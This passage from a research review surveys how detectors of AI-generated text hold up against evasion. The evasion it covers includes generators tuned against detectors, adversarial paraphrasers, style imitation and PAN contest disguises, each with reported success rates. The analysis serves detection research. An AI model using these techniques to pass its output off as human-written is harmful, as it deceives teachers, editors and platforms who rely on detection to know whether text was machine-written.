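| 200 | 2.83 | 0.98 | 69% |

With 200 texts the ranking is almost perfect, but at a strict threshold the detector still misses nearly a third of the machine sources. When Chakraborty and colleagues tested pairs of texts, the score rose from 0.73 to 0.97. This arithmetic predicts only about 0.81, so the pairs probably also helped the classifier in some other way.

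The calculation assumes the texts are independent, but texts by the same writer are not. Some people always write in long, even sentences, and averaging more of their work will not make it look less like a machine's. Suppose a tenth of the variation in scores, for people and machines alike, is between sources rather than between texts from the same source. Averaging 50 texts then gives an AUROC of 0.66, and no number of texts raises it above 0.68. To do better, a detector would need to examine something other than this average.

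Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that dependence between texts only increases the number of texts needed for detection. But they assume that the texts fall into independent groups, as when a long document moves between unrelated topics. That assumption can fail because a writer's habits can run through all the groups.

The reply works best for social media accounts and bots, which may produce hundreds of posts, and does little for a teacher with one essay. Longer texts generally give a detector more evidence, but the sentences in one essay are not independent samples, because they share an author, a topic and an assignment.

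It also assumes that the source stays the same while the detector collects texts. Under strong assumptions, Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* that repeated rewriting can bring machine text close to one person's writing, though stricter limits on acceptable rewrites can slow this. If adaptation reduced the gap in the example from 0.2 to 0.02 standard deviations, matching the AUROC of 0.84 would take 5,000 texts instead of 50. Pooling can still work when adaptation leaves a larger gap, and it restored detection in Rivera Soto and colleagues' experiments.

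### Who moves last

The theorems compare two fixed sources, but in practice the detector and the generator respond to each other. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this kind of contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds to it. The first player publishes a classifier, and the second then changes its data, at some penalty to itself, to get a more favorable result.

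The example with features A and B shows how much it can matter which side moves first. If a company publishes the A + B detector and cannot change it, the generator's owner can adapt and reduce the detector's AUROC to 0.50. If the company sees the adapted texts first, it can switch to B − A and raise the AUROC to 0.93. If each side chooses at random without knowing the other's choice, the average AUROC is 0.72.

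A company that has to commit to a detector first can avoid the bad outcomes by planning for how the generator will adapt. For example, a detector that measures only B scores 0.86 against both the original generator and the adapted one. This gives up some accuracy on the original generator to protect against the adapted one, and it works only if B is too hard to change.

In practice both sides can move repeatedly. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) that the side that updates faster gets to respond to the other. If a spam filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to plan for the filter's next version rather than its current one.

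Detector companies may find this speed hard to achieve. Email users report the spam that gets through, which gives the filter fresh examples, but students who submit undetected machine-written essays have no reason to report them. A company can, however, check an old essay again with a newer detector after the student can no longer change it. That helps an investigation months later more than a teacher who needs to grade the essay now.

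Access to the other side's system matters as well as speed. Lowd and Meek proved that someone who sees only a linear classifier's verdicts can closely estimate its weights, and that the number of queries needed grows at a manageable rate with the number of features. Keeping the weights secret is therefore not enough if anyone can submit unlimited texts. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the features and can change each one separately, which they call an idealisation. In prose, splitting a sentence changes the mean sentence length, the spread of sentence lengths and the punctuation rate together.

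Fortune (2025) describes a dilemma for detector companies, which have to make a detector publicly available for it to be useful, even though public access also helps people evade it. A detector's developer doesn't always have the same access to the generator. As Garland notes, the developer can collect samples from public chatbots but not from a model that someone has tuned privately.

Keeping a classifier's rule partly secret can help. In a toy example in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), announcing two possible rules instead of revealing the one in use raises the classifier's payoff from 2/3 to 1. For essays, however, secrecy would stop a teacher from showing the student how the text got its score.

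Changing a text to evade a detector can also make the text less useful to the adversary. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the adversary changes a message only if the benefit of fooling the classifier outweighs the drawbacks of the changes, so a spammer would not change an email so much that it no longer sells the product. A student would face a similar limit if the changes that got an essay past the detector also earned it a worse grade than an honest attempt. A detector that can be beaten can therefore still be useful, provided that the drawbacks of beating it outweigh the benefits.

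### Whether hand-designed features are easy targets

Hand-designed features help the evader in several ways. Shan and colleagues' detector uses only 14, researchers publish the definitions, and a computer can calculate most of the features almost instantly. Reducing a text to a few numbers also discards evidence. Schnell notes that a crude score can reduce the separation between two sources but never increase it. The total variation (TV) distance between the feature values of human and machine texts is therefore no larger than the TV distance between the texts themselves, and a generator that matches people on those values would defeat every detector that uses only them.

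The necessary changes may also be small. If a detector sums 14 independent, equally weighted features, and machine text differs from human text by half a standard deviation on each, its AUROC is 0.91. A generator that changed only one feature would have to shift it by seven standard deviations to cancel the total difference, which would probably ruin the text. Shifting every feature by half a standard deviation would also cancel it, and a reader might not notice.

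The main counterargument is that style features describe how a text reads, so changing them can damage the text. Rivera Soto and colleagues add that people have no common style for a generator to aim at, and that tuning it only to seem less machine-like does not give it the consistent habits of any particular person. Their evidence concerns style embeddings, which contain much more detail about individual writers than a short list of hand-designed features does. The human averages of those features do give a generator a target, even if no person writes exactly like the average.

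Some features also take much more effort to change than others. Joining two short sentences changes the spread of sentence lengths without affecting the meaning, and removing bold type changes no words. Features that measure how people and things recur from sentence to sentence are harder to change without reorganising the text. If the effort is proportional to the size of the change, Lowd and Meek's result implies that adding hard-to-change features gives little protection while the detector still gives a large weight to an easy one.

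Ordinary training does not account for how hard each feature is to change. It gives the largest weights to the features that best separate the training texts. In Pudasaini and colleagues' detectors, these included features sensitive to formatting and length, both of which a user can change with almost no effort.

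## Experiments with generators tuned against a detector

In detector-guided tuning, researchers train a generator further, rewarding it for text that a chosen detector scores as human. That detector then usually fails to detect the tuned generator's text. The effect on other detectors varies much more. It also matters more in practice, because whoever tunes a generator may not know which detector will check its output.

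### Early attacks on single detectors

In *How well can machine-generated texts be identified* (2024), Schneider, Steuber and colleagues tuned tweet generators to evade BERT, a neural classifier. Before tuning, BERT had an F1 above 0.92 against every generator, while simple classifiers that counted words were only 60–80% accurate. Tuning cut BERT's F1 to between 0.004 and 0.146 on tweets from four models, and to 0.173 in a repeat with news articles. If the test contained equal numbers of human and machine tweets, an F1 of 0.004 means that BERT caught about one machine tweet in 500.

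Some of the tuned tweets made little sense, such as "flush those lemons. This food ain't good", which earned a high reward during tuning. The model that evaded BERT best did so only after the researchers relaxed their grammar requirement. They called the risk "more theoretical than practical" because the tuning took a lot of computing power and careful adjustment.

In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B against ten detectors, four of them commercial, for a few hundred dollars. In under a day, the AUROC of a RoBERTa detector released by OpenAI fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and the model predicted ordinary web text almost as well as before. When they let the model drift further from its original state, the AUROC fell to about 0.3.

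Tuning the generator further to evade the detector made its writing worse. When GPT-4 compared tuned and untuned texts for fluency, it preferred the tuned text 52% of the time at a detector AUROC of 0.62, but only 41% of the time at 0.28. Human raters slightly preferred the untuned text even at 0.62.

Two further tests used tasks closer to classroom assignments. Tuning the chat version of Llama-2 reduced the RoBERTa detector's AUROC on its essays from 0.83 to 0.26. Tuning it on general instructions that included no essays still reduced the AUROC to 0.43, so someone cheating would not need to tune a model separately for each kind of assignment. For creative writing, Nicks and colleagues tuned a different model against Originality, the commercial detector that had done best in their earlier tests.

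| Generator | Originality's AUROC | Machine texts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.94 | 89% |
| After one round of tuning | 0.85 | 32% |
| After two rounds | 0.71 | 23% |

At a threshold strict enough for a school, the detector caught nearly two thirds fewer AI-generated texts than before, even though its AUROC was still 0.85.

Nicks and colleagues concluded that people should stop relying on detectors and that robust detection "may be unsolvable in practical settings". The experiments support the first claim better than the second. The six open detectors were all neural or likelihood-based, and none used hand-designed style features or style embeddings. Some of the commercial results are also hard to interpret. Winston had an AUROC of only 0.53 before the generator was tuned, and the paper gives two conflicting scores for GPTZero after tuning, 0.57 and 0.16.

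### Whether evasion carries over

Nicks and colleagues also ran every open detector on text from the generators tuned against the others. The table gives AUROC for three of the tuned generators. Log-probability and log-rank are simple likelihood-based detectors, while DetectGPT and DetectLLM measure how a text's predictability changes after slight rewording.

| Detector tested | Untuned | Tuned against RoBERTa-large | Tuned against log-probability | Tuned against DetectGPT |
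|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Log-probability | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Log-rank | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| DetectLLM | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Evasion carried over well between detectors that work in similar ways. Tuning a generator against one RoBERTa detector also helped it evade the other, but had no effect on DetectGPT. Tuning against DetectGPT made the text slightly easier for both RoBERTa detectors to catch. One exception was a generator tuned against log-rank, which lowered RoBERTa-large's score to 0.58, further than tuning against RoBERTa-large itself did.

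Nicks and colleagues propose that generators tuned against a hard-to-beat detector are the most likely to evade other detectors too, because hard-to-beat detectors rely on features that any accurate detector would use. The log-probability detector fits this explanation, since tuning against it made its own score collapse but did not affect the RoBERTa detectors. But the trend they plot rests on five detectors, after they left out DetectGPT as an outlier.

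*StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) later found much stronger transfer. It tuned a machine-text paraphraser against two detectors at once, then tested it on two others.

| Detector | Used in tuning? | AUROC before | AUROC after | Caught at 1% false positives, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Yes | 0.806 | 0.691 | 20.3% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 0.661 | 0.089 | 38.8% | 0.2% |
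| Binoculars | No | 0.705 | 0.055 | 36.7% | 0.2% |
| MAGE's neural detector | No | 0.983 | 0.891 | 84.3% | 8.9% |

Paraphrasing without tuning left MAGE's detection rate at 72.0%, so most of the drop came from the tuning. MAGE still ranked most machine texts above most human ones, but almost no machine texts scored above the strictest threshold.

Ranganath and Ramesh interpret this as a sign of a broad weakness rather than a trick that works on one target. But each unseen detector closely resembles one of the targets. Binoculars is likelihood-based, like Fast-DetectGPT, and MAGE's detector is a fine-tuned neural classifier, like RoBERTa. The experiment included no stylometric detector.

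The paraphrases were also poor. A language model rated their quality 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for ordinary paraphrases. An automatic test of whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other scored 0.32, compared with 0.97. The tuned text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a language model, was more than five times that of the original under GPT-2. That would explain the AUROC values near zero, since likelihood-based detectors classify unpredictable text as human. As with the repetition penalty, a second threshold for text that looks too human might catch much of the tuned text.

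Transfer looked weaker in a contest. PAN, a series of shared tasks on text analysis, has run its detection task since 2025 in what *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) calls a builder–breaker style, in which some teams build detectors and others, at a partner event called ELOQUENT, submit texts meant to defeat them. The teams submitting texts cannot see the detectors, so Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, tuned a small Llama model against a neural detector they had modelled on a strong entry from the year before.

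The stand-in classified 1.5% of the untuned model's texts as human and 98.5% of the tuned model's. The second figure counts the best of several attempts at each text, selected using the stand-in. On a single attempt, 59.1% were classified as human, but the test had only 66 texts, so the true single-attempt rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 70%. In the contest, their two entries came sixth and seventh, in the middle of the ranking. Tommasel and Rodriguez attribute this to the generators having learned the weaknesses of one detector.

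Most of these generators are small, but large ones can evidently evade some detectors too. *Humanizing the Machine* (2024) used a small tuned model to steer a large one. On one collection, the AUROC of a log-rank detector fell from 0.94 to 0.47 on text from Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. When Fast-DetectGPT had access to the generator's own probabilities, its AUROC fell only from 1.00 to 0.98 on the same model, but it fell from 0.83 to 0.33 on Mixtral. How much a detector's AUROC will fall is hard to predict.

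### What happened to hand-designed features

*Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on feature-based detectors. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) to prefer human texts to the models' own. In a second version, they used the pairs of human and machine texts that differed most on the ten features that a feature-based classifier had relied on most to tell the two apart. Neither version used a detector's scores as a reward.

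They tested six detectors, including a support vector machine that used many hand-designed measures of vocabulary, grammar and sentence structure. They trained it and a RoBERTa classifier on the untuned models' texts. The table gives macro F1 for Llama before and after one round of the first version.

| Detector | News, before | News, after | Abstracts, before | Abstracts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
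| Hand-designed features | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| RoBERTa | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Binoculars | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| MAGE | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| LLM-DetectAIve | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RADAR | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Detection scores fell by an average of 35 percentage points on Llama's news articles and 6 on its scientific abstracts, compared with about 9 and 5 for Gemma. Neither kind of detector was consistently more robust. The feature-based detector lost almost nothing on Llama's abstracts and a quarter of its score on Llama's news articles, where RoBERTa lost more. On Gemma's news articles, the feature-based detector fell from 0.97 to 0.70 while RoBERTa stayed at 0.99.

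MAGE's drop in performance looks even worse at a fixed false positive rate. At 5%, it detected 99.7% of the untuned Llama news texts, but only 5.7% after the first version of the tuning (little better than the 5% expected from guessing) and 17.6% after the second. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected only 5.4% of the untuned texts, so its near-perfect result depended on a lenient threshold.

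Pedrotti and colleagues measured how much the distribution of each feature differed between machine-written and human-written news texts. A value of 0 in the table means the two distributions are identical.

| Feature | Untuned Llama | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio over 100 words | 0.405 | 0.213 | 0.052 |
| Share of proper nouns | 0.261 | 0.105 | 0.134 |
| Sentence length | 0.427 | 0.568 | 0.489 |
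| Share of nouns | 0.341 | 0.579 | 0.467 |
| Word length | 0.274 | 0.663 | 0.561 |
| Share of content words | 0.103 | 0.635 | 0.447 |

Vocabulary variety and the use of names moved towards human values. But the first version, which did more damage to the feature-based detector on news, moved 13 of the 18 reported features further from human writing. The tuned text differed from human writing in new ways, and the detector's fixed weights no longer fitted it.

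For two groups, Pillai's trace is the between-group share of the variance in the weighted sum of features that best separates them. If the groups are equal in size and their sums follow bell curves of equal width, this weighted sum classifies a share Φ(√(V / (1 − V))) of texts correctly, where V is the trace.

| News texts | Pillai's trace | Accuracy of the best weighted sum | Actual detector's macro F1, Llama | Gemma |
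|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.763 | 96% | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| First version | 0.764 | 96% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Second version | 0.714 | 94% | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The features still separated human from machine text about as well as before, just as B − A still worked in the two-feature example after A + B had failed. The 96% is somewhat optimistic because it was measured on the same texts used to find the weights. Finding those weights also requires samples of the tuned text.

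Gemma's second round of tuning is another reason not to take the low scores as evidence of human-like style. In the first version, the feature-based detector's score on news climbed back from 0.70 to 0.96 after the second round.

Targeting the features the detector relied on most was not a reliable way to evade it either. On news, the second version reduced the detector's performance less than the first did. When Pedrotti and colleagues removed those ten features from the detector, its accuracy fell by only about one point, so the remaining features carried much the same information, which is an advantage of long feature lists over short ones.

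Tuning changed Tommasel and Rodriguez's generator differently. Its texts became easier to read and repeated more word pairs. Their average length fell from 551 words to 374, and their type-token ratio fell from 0.478 to 0.414. By the rough length correction used earlier, the untuned model's ratio at 374 words would be about 0.56, so the loss of variety was larger than the raw ratios suggest. Tommasel and Rodriguez did not run a feature-based detector on these texts, but one that treats a narrow vocabulary as a sign of machine writing would probably have caught them more easily.

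### A style detector that held up

Rivera Soto and colleagues tested a detector based on style embeddings against the same kind of tuning. The detector compares a text with 100 samples of a model's writing and flags the text if the style is similar. They tuned three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and had them write Reddit comments. As a control, they built a second detector that used the same 100 samples but compared meaning instead of style. The table gives the average AUROC.

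| Tuned against | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Meaning embedding | Style embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| The style detector | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Generators tuned to evade Fast-DetectGPT also evaded Binoculars, a related detector, but not the style detector. The control shows that having 100 samples does not by itself explain the high scores.

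The last row is weaker evidence than it appears. Tuning against the style detector barely changed any score, which could mean that style is hard to disguise or that this tuning method failed to find a way. A better method might still evade the detector.

The 100 samples came from the untuned version of each model. This is realistic if the tuned generator was made from a public model that the detector's owner can identify. In a separate test without tuning, the style detector scored only slightly lower when its samples came from a different model than the one it had to detect. The test used a version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates up to 1%. On comments by Mistral-Nemo, for instance, the detector scored 0.81 with that model's own samples and 0.75 or 0.76 with samples from two Qwen models. All three are modest-sized chat models, so the result may not extend to a very different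 generator.

The comments were also only 32 to 128 tokens long, or a few sentences. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars performed poorly on them even before tuning, so the table is weak evidence of how much tuning a generator would reduce their accuracy on a full essay.

This result also can't be assumed to hold for feature-based detectors, because a style embedding holds much more detail about a writer than a list of measurements does. None of the nine detectors in Rivera Soto and colleagues' main comparison used hand-designed features. The closest evidence on detectors that do is still Pedrotti and colleagues' support vector machine, which held up on abstracts but not on news.

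### Imitating a particular person

If people have no common style to imitate, a generator might do better by imitating one person's. Rivera Soto and colleagues built a system that rewrites machine text in a chosen writer's style, and tuned it to evade detection. On single texts from this system, all nine detectors performed close to chance, including three based on style embeddings.

Imitating a writer's style without training to evade detection was not enough to evade both detectors. TinyStyler, a program that rewrites text in a chosen style, lowered the style detector's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.87 but raised that of Binoculars from 0.79 to 0.92. Asking GPT-4o-mini to imitate a writer left the style detector's AUROC at 0.98.

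The imitations kept most of the original meaning, with an average similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.93 for plain paraphrases. They also picked up habits of casual online writing, such as the misspelling "consistancy" in a blender review and a blog post written entirely in capitals. Such text passes on Reddit but would be unsuitable for a student's assignment.

### Pooling several texts

Averaging a detector's scores over several texts made the generators detectable again. On Reddit, five comments were enough to detect the generator tuned against Fast-DetectGPT, while the imitation system stayed hard to detect with up to about 50. The imitation system had not been trained on blogs, and there it became detectable with about five texts.

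Rivera Soto and colleagues repeated the test with newer models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the best detector's score on blogs, again counting only false positive rates up to 1%, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Blog posts averaged | Unaltered machine text | Imitation system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.907 | 0.590 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.868 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

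If this measure is scaled in the usual way, 0.590 means the detector caught about 18% of the machine texts on average over those false positive rates, and 0.868 means about 74%. On Reddit, averaging ten comments by the newer models gave only 0.676.

On essays, with five paragraphs to average over, the best detector scored 1.00 against one way of running the imitation system and 0.74 against another.

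These figures probably overstate how much pooling helps. For each number of texts, Rivera Soto and colleagues report whichever of the nine detectors did best, but an investigator has to choose one beforehand. A bigger concern is that the Reddit data contain 12,000 human comments by 12,000 different people, so a pool of 50 human comments must mix many writers. Mixing cancels out the individual habits that would persist in 50 comments by one person, so the test is poor evidence about the risk of falsely accusing someone who writes like a machine.

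Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that accusations should rest on several texts by the same person, which schools, journals and websites often already have. But if a student wrote nine essays and had a tuned generator write the tenth, averaging all ten would shrink the generated essay's difference from the student's own writing to a tenth of its size.

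## Tests of detectors rebuilt to resist evasion

Researchers have also tried to build better detectors, rather than pooling several texts to get more out of existing ones. They have trained detectors on more generators, trained them on deliberately altered text, added stylometric features to a neural model, and trained the detector against an evader that learns at the same time. Most of these attempts improved some score, but how much the improvement matters depends on whether the evader then had a chance to adapt to the new detector.

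In a static test, the evader has never seen the new detector, and the evasive texts are often older than it. In a responsive test, the evader can query the new detector or tune a generator against it, then try again. Passing a static test shows that a detector resists the evasions in that test, which is useful because many people will reuse a known trick, but it is weak evidence about a generator tuned afterwards. Rivera Soto and colleagues ran a responsive test by tuning generators against their own style detector, but few other defenders have done so.

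### Style features against word swaps

In *Adversarial Robustness of Neural-Statistical Features in Detection of Generative Transformers*, Crothers, Japkowicz and colleagues (2022) made an early argument for adding style features to detectors. They trained support vector machines to tell human web text from the output of a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model. One detector used ten statistical features, including two readability formulas and measures of how steeply word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest. Another used 1,024 numbers that the neural model RoBERTa computes from a text, and a third used both sets.

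Crothers and colleagues then attacked each detector with TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms, and DeepWordBug, which makes small spelling changes. Both programs had access to the detector's confidence and searched for edits that would make it misclassify the text. The 200 texts included both human and machine writing, so an attack could also succeed by getting a human text flagged as machine-written.

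| Features | Accuracy before attack | After word swaps | After spelling changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.780 | 0.030 | 0.300 |
| Statistical | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.680 |
| Both | 0.810 | 0.585 | 0.745 |

The statistical features were more robust than the neural ones. Word swaps reversed 96% of the RoBERTa-based detector's correct verdicts but only 16% of the statistical detector's. The detector that combined both kinds of features was the most accurate before the attack and kept most of the statistical detector's robustness.

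This attacker could respond to each detector, which most later studies don't allow, but only by changing words or letters. The two features with the most weight were the Gunning-Fog and Flesch readability formulas, which both depend on mean sentence length. Neither attack program splits or joins sentences, so the most obvious way to change those features went untested. Tuning a generator can change sentence length and vocabulary together. After such tuning, Pedrotti and colleagues' feature-based detector, also a support vector machine, lost a quarter of its score on Llama's news articles.

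Crothers and colleagues also found that successful word swaps damaged the text more when they targeted the statistical detector. MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, fell by 0.095, compared with 0.012 for the RoBERTa-based detector. But only about 22 attacks on the statistical detector succeeded, so the larger figure comes from very few texts. Robustness to tampering did not help the detectors identify text from a newer model. On unaltered GPT-3 text, the statistical detector was 58.5% accurate and the combined one 60.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

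### Training a detector against its own evader

RADAR, which Hu, Chen and Ho published in 2023, was the first AI-text detector trained jointly with an evader. The evader is a paraphraser that rewrites machine text and is rewarded when the detector scores the result as human. The detector trains on human texts, machine texts and the paraphrases, and the two improve in turn until training ends. After that, the detector stops changing, but anyone who downloads it can keep tuning a generator against it.

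On news articles, RADAR's worst result in Dugan and colleagues' tests was far better than the worst results of Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, and its performance fell less than that of the other five detectors when Pedrotti and colleagues tuned Llama. On Pedrotti and colleagues' scientific abstracts, however, RADAR did little better than a detector that gives every text the same label, even before any tuning. Training against a paraphraser may have made RADAR harder to fool on news, but evidently did not prepare it for every type of text.

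Neither study tuned a generator against RADAR itself. Both are therefore static tests of a detector that owes its design to a responsive idea.

### The 2025 contest

The PAN contests come closest to a repeated match between detectors and evaders. *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers built disguised text into the 2025 test. They gave models summaries of human texts and told them to follow the original writer's style. For some texts they also asked for the style of a seven-year-old, unusual word order or alliteration. They raised the temperature of one model and ran other texts through a paraphraser. Evaders at the partner event, ELOQUENT, supplied a further 285 machine texts. Some of the human writers had also disguised their style.

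Twenty-four teams entered detectors. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the parts of the test. The overall score is the mean of five measures, including AUROC and F1.

| Place | Detector | Overall score | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuned Qwen3-14B | 0.989 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 4 | Correlations between terms and documents | 0.925 | 8.2% | 10.3% |
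| 7 | Fine-tuned BERT | 0.922 | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| – | Organisers' baseline, weighted word-sequence counts | 0.922 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| 13 | Stylometric and word-frequency features | 0.901 | 2.9% | 16.2% |
| 15 | StylOch, stylometric frequencies | 0.897 | 12.4% | 15.0% |
| 19 | 25 stylometric and 25 predictability features | 0.890 | 8.7% | 15.2% |
| 21 | RoBERTa, heavily altered training text | 0.870 | 100% | 0% |
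| 23 | DistilBERT with five stylometric features | 0.831 | 72.9% | 5.7% |

The stylometric entries finished in the middle and lower part of the field, below a simple baseline that counts short sequences of words. But most neural entries were not far ahead of them. Only 0.031 separated third place from fifteenth, while the winner, a neural detector, led second place by twice that much.

*StylOch at PAN* (Ochab, Matias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on text from many models could make a stylometric detector robust. The detector used LightGBM with several thousand frequencies of words, parts of speech and grammatical relations. It was trained on 563,571 texts with 348 model labels, and only 23,704 of those texts came from the contest's own training data. The baseline used only the contest data and scored higher. Ochab and colleagues did not report a version without the extra texts,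 so it is unclear whether those texts helped or hurt. About 57% came from MAGE, whose models are older than most of those in the test. El Attar and colleagues found that adding text from many older models to the training data can make a linear detector worse at catching recent chatbots.

(Przystalski and colleagues' F1 of 0.823 for their 2025 entry, against the winner's 0.898, appears to predate the correction of a scoring error. The final figures for StylOch and the winner are 0.891 and 0.989.)

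**Altered training text.** In the winning entry, *mdok of KInIT*, Macko (2025) replaced characters in part of the training data with lookalikes. He also chose between versions of the detector by their scores on data from 18 other collections in seven languages. Bevendorff and colleagues credit his success to these two steps. The second-place team added shortened, paraphrased and character-swapped texts to its training data. The 21st-place team similarly used synonyms, reordered sentences, inserted noise and texts from extra models, but its detector flagged every human text in the test. Its AUROC was still 0.864, so the main fault was a misplaced threshold.

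The DistilBERT entry added word length, sentence length, punctuation, type-token ratio and a measure of character variety to a neural classifier, and it wrongly flagged 73% of human texts as AI-generated. A plain fine-tuned BERT came seventh. The two detectors also differed in base model and training, so the five features may not have caused the errors, but adding them did not guarantee robustness. Fröhling and Zubiaga's combinations had done better, but on sources that each detector had been trained on.

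### How disguise changed the scores

StylOch's overall score fell from 0.921 on undisguised text to 0.897 on the full test. The baseline fell from 0.940 to 0.922, and Macko's detector from 0.991 to 0.989. These drops understate the effect of disguise, because the full test includes the undisguised texts. StylOch's AUROC fell from 0.958 on undisguised text to 0.884 on a set containing most of the ELOQUENT evaders' texts. The 0.884 figure may be too low, since the scoring error affected the ELOQUENT texts and Ochab and colleagues may have recorded the figure before the correction.

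Alliteration, lists of random words in the prompt and a temperature of 1.1, the highest at which the model still wrote sensibly, had no significant effect on detection. Paraphrasing and the child's style evaded most detectors, and unusual word order had a moderate effect. These three techniques worked better against the ten leading detectors than against the detectors as a whole. Bevendorff and colleagues suspect that the leading detectors had overfitted to the contest's text types.

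Macko's detector missed 42% of the paraphrased texts, but the other evasion methods did not affect it. The failure on paraphrased texts is hard to interpret because the paraphraser often produced runs of punctuation, and sometimes apparently random tokens, that no student could hand in.

The ELOQUENT evaders' success varied just as much. Averaged over all the detectors, the share of texts missed ranged from 8% to 63% across the sets. The most successful set had been machine-translated out of English and back. An earlier version by the same team, with the same languages and model, got only 28% of its texts past the detectors. With 22 texts in each set, chance results on a few texts can change these rates substantially.

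Evaders did worse in 2024, but the detectors had an easier task that year because they saw a human text and a machine text side by side and had to pick the human one. The evaders' improvement in 2025 therefore does not clearly show that they were learning faster than the defenders. Evaders also could not try again after seeing a detector's verdict.

### A second year

PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) warned entrants to expect new models and unknown methods of disguising text in the test. The organisers told models to imitate a specific human author, and kept the text types the same.

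Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, combined a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a classifier using character and word sequences, and decision trees that included 44 stylometric features. The detector scored 0.979 on the 2025 test set but 0.891 on the 2026 one, where it came seventh. Some of the gap may come from familiarity with the 2025 material, since the 2026 training data reused news texts from the year before. Even so, the high score against the 2025 evasion methods was a poor guide to performance against those used in 2026. Condrey reports no results that isolate the 44 features, so their contribution is unknown.

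The runner-up was a neural detector. Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, reports that it scored 0.974 overall, compared with 0.887 for Condrey's entry. Thorat attributes the result to careful selection of training texts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because two neural models he trained on the same selection scored 0.96 and 0.882.

Condrey also entered a related contest, on whether a person or a model had written the solution to a problem. The result bears on the dispute over vocabulary richness. All the training texts were about mathematics, while 84% of the test texts were about business, finance or coding. Condrey added seven vocabulary measures, such as the share of words used only once, to a feature-based classifier. They raised its F1 by 0.172 on validation data, which resembled the training data, but by only 0.009 on the test data.

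He had argued that a feature will keep working when the subject changes if it still takes meaningful values on the new texts, as these measures do. His own result is the best objection to that theory, because every text has a share of words used once, but the gap in that share between human and machine texts can shrink or reverse.

Evaders in these contests can respond to detectors only after a delay. Tommasel and Rodriguez, for example, modelled their stand-in detector on one from 2025 but faced detectors built for 2026, which may partly explain their middling result. PAN's contests are more realistic tests than a fixed benchmark because both sides change, but they provide little evidence about an evader who can query the current detector repeatedly.

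### Measuring how a text changes when rewritten

*StyleDecipher* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite a text and measures how much changes, on the premise that a language model changes human writing more than machine writing. The detector measures how many word sequences the two versions share, how many edits separate them, and how close their meanings are according to a neural embedding. A decision-tree classifier then uses these measurements to label the text as human or machine-written. Despite its name, the detector does not measure sentence length, grammar or vocabulary variety.

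In the main comparison, StyleDecipher had an average AUROC of 0.893 across news, code, essays and reviews. RAIDAR, an earlier detector that also relies on rewriting, averaged 0.871. StyleDecipher scored highest on essays and reviews, but other detectors beat it on news and code.

GPT-3.5 Turbo had also written the machine texts in that comparison, so the test mostly shows what happens when a model rewrites its own output. Text from another company's newer model might change more when GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites it, and so look more human. Length could also skew the results, because the formula for shared word sequences, as printed, does not divide by the length of the text. A long text therefore tends to score higher than a short one, whoever wrote it.

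To test robustness, Li and colleagues altered finished texts with TextAttack, a library of automated edits. On reviews, several rival detectors lost more than 10% of their AUROC, while StyleDecipher's rose slightly. The edits were probably not chosen to defeat StyleDecipher, because an attack that searched for such edits could hardly have raised its AUROC.

Testing whether StyleDecipher resists a generator tuned to evade it would require training one to produce text that GPT-3.5 Turbo changes heavily when rewriting. The robustness test included no such generator, so StyleDecipher has so far shown resistance only to automated edits of older models' text.

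### What it takes to keep up

Every remedy that relies on training needs fresh samples of generated text. For the 2026 contest, Thorat generated about 74,000 texts with eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and trained on nearly 1.2 million texts from three collections.

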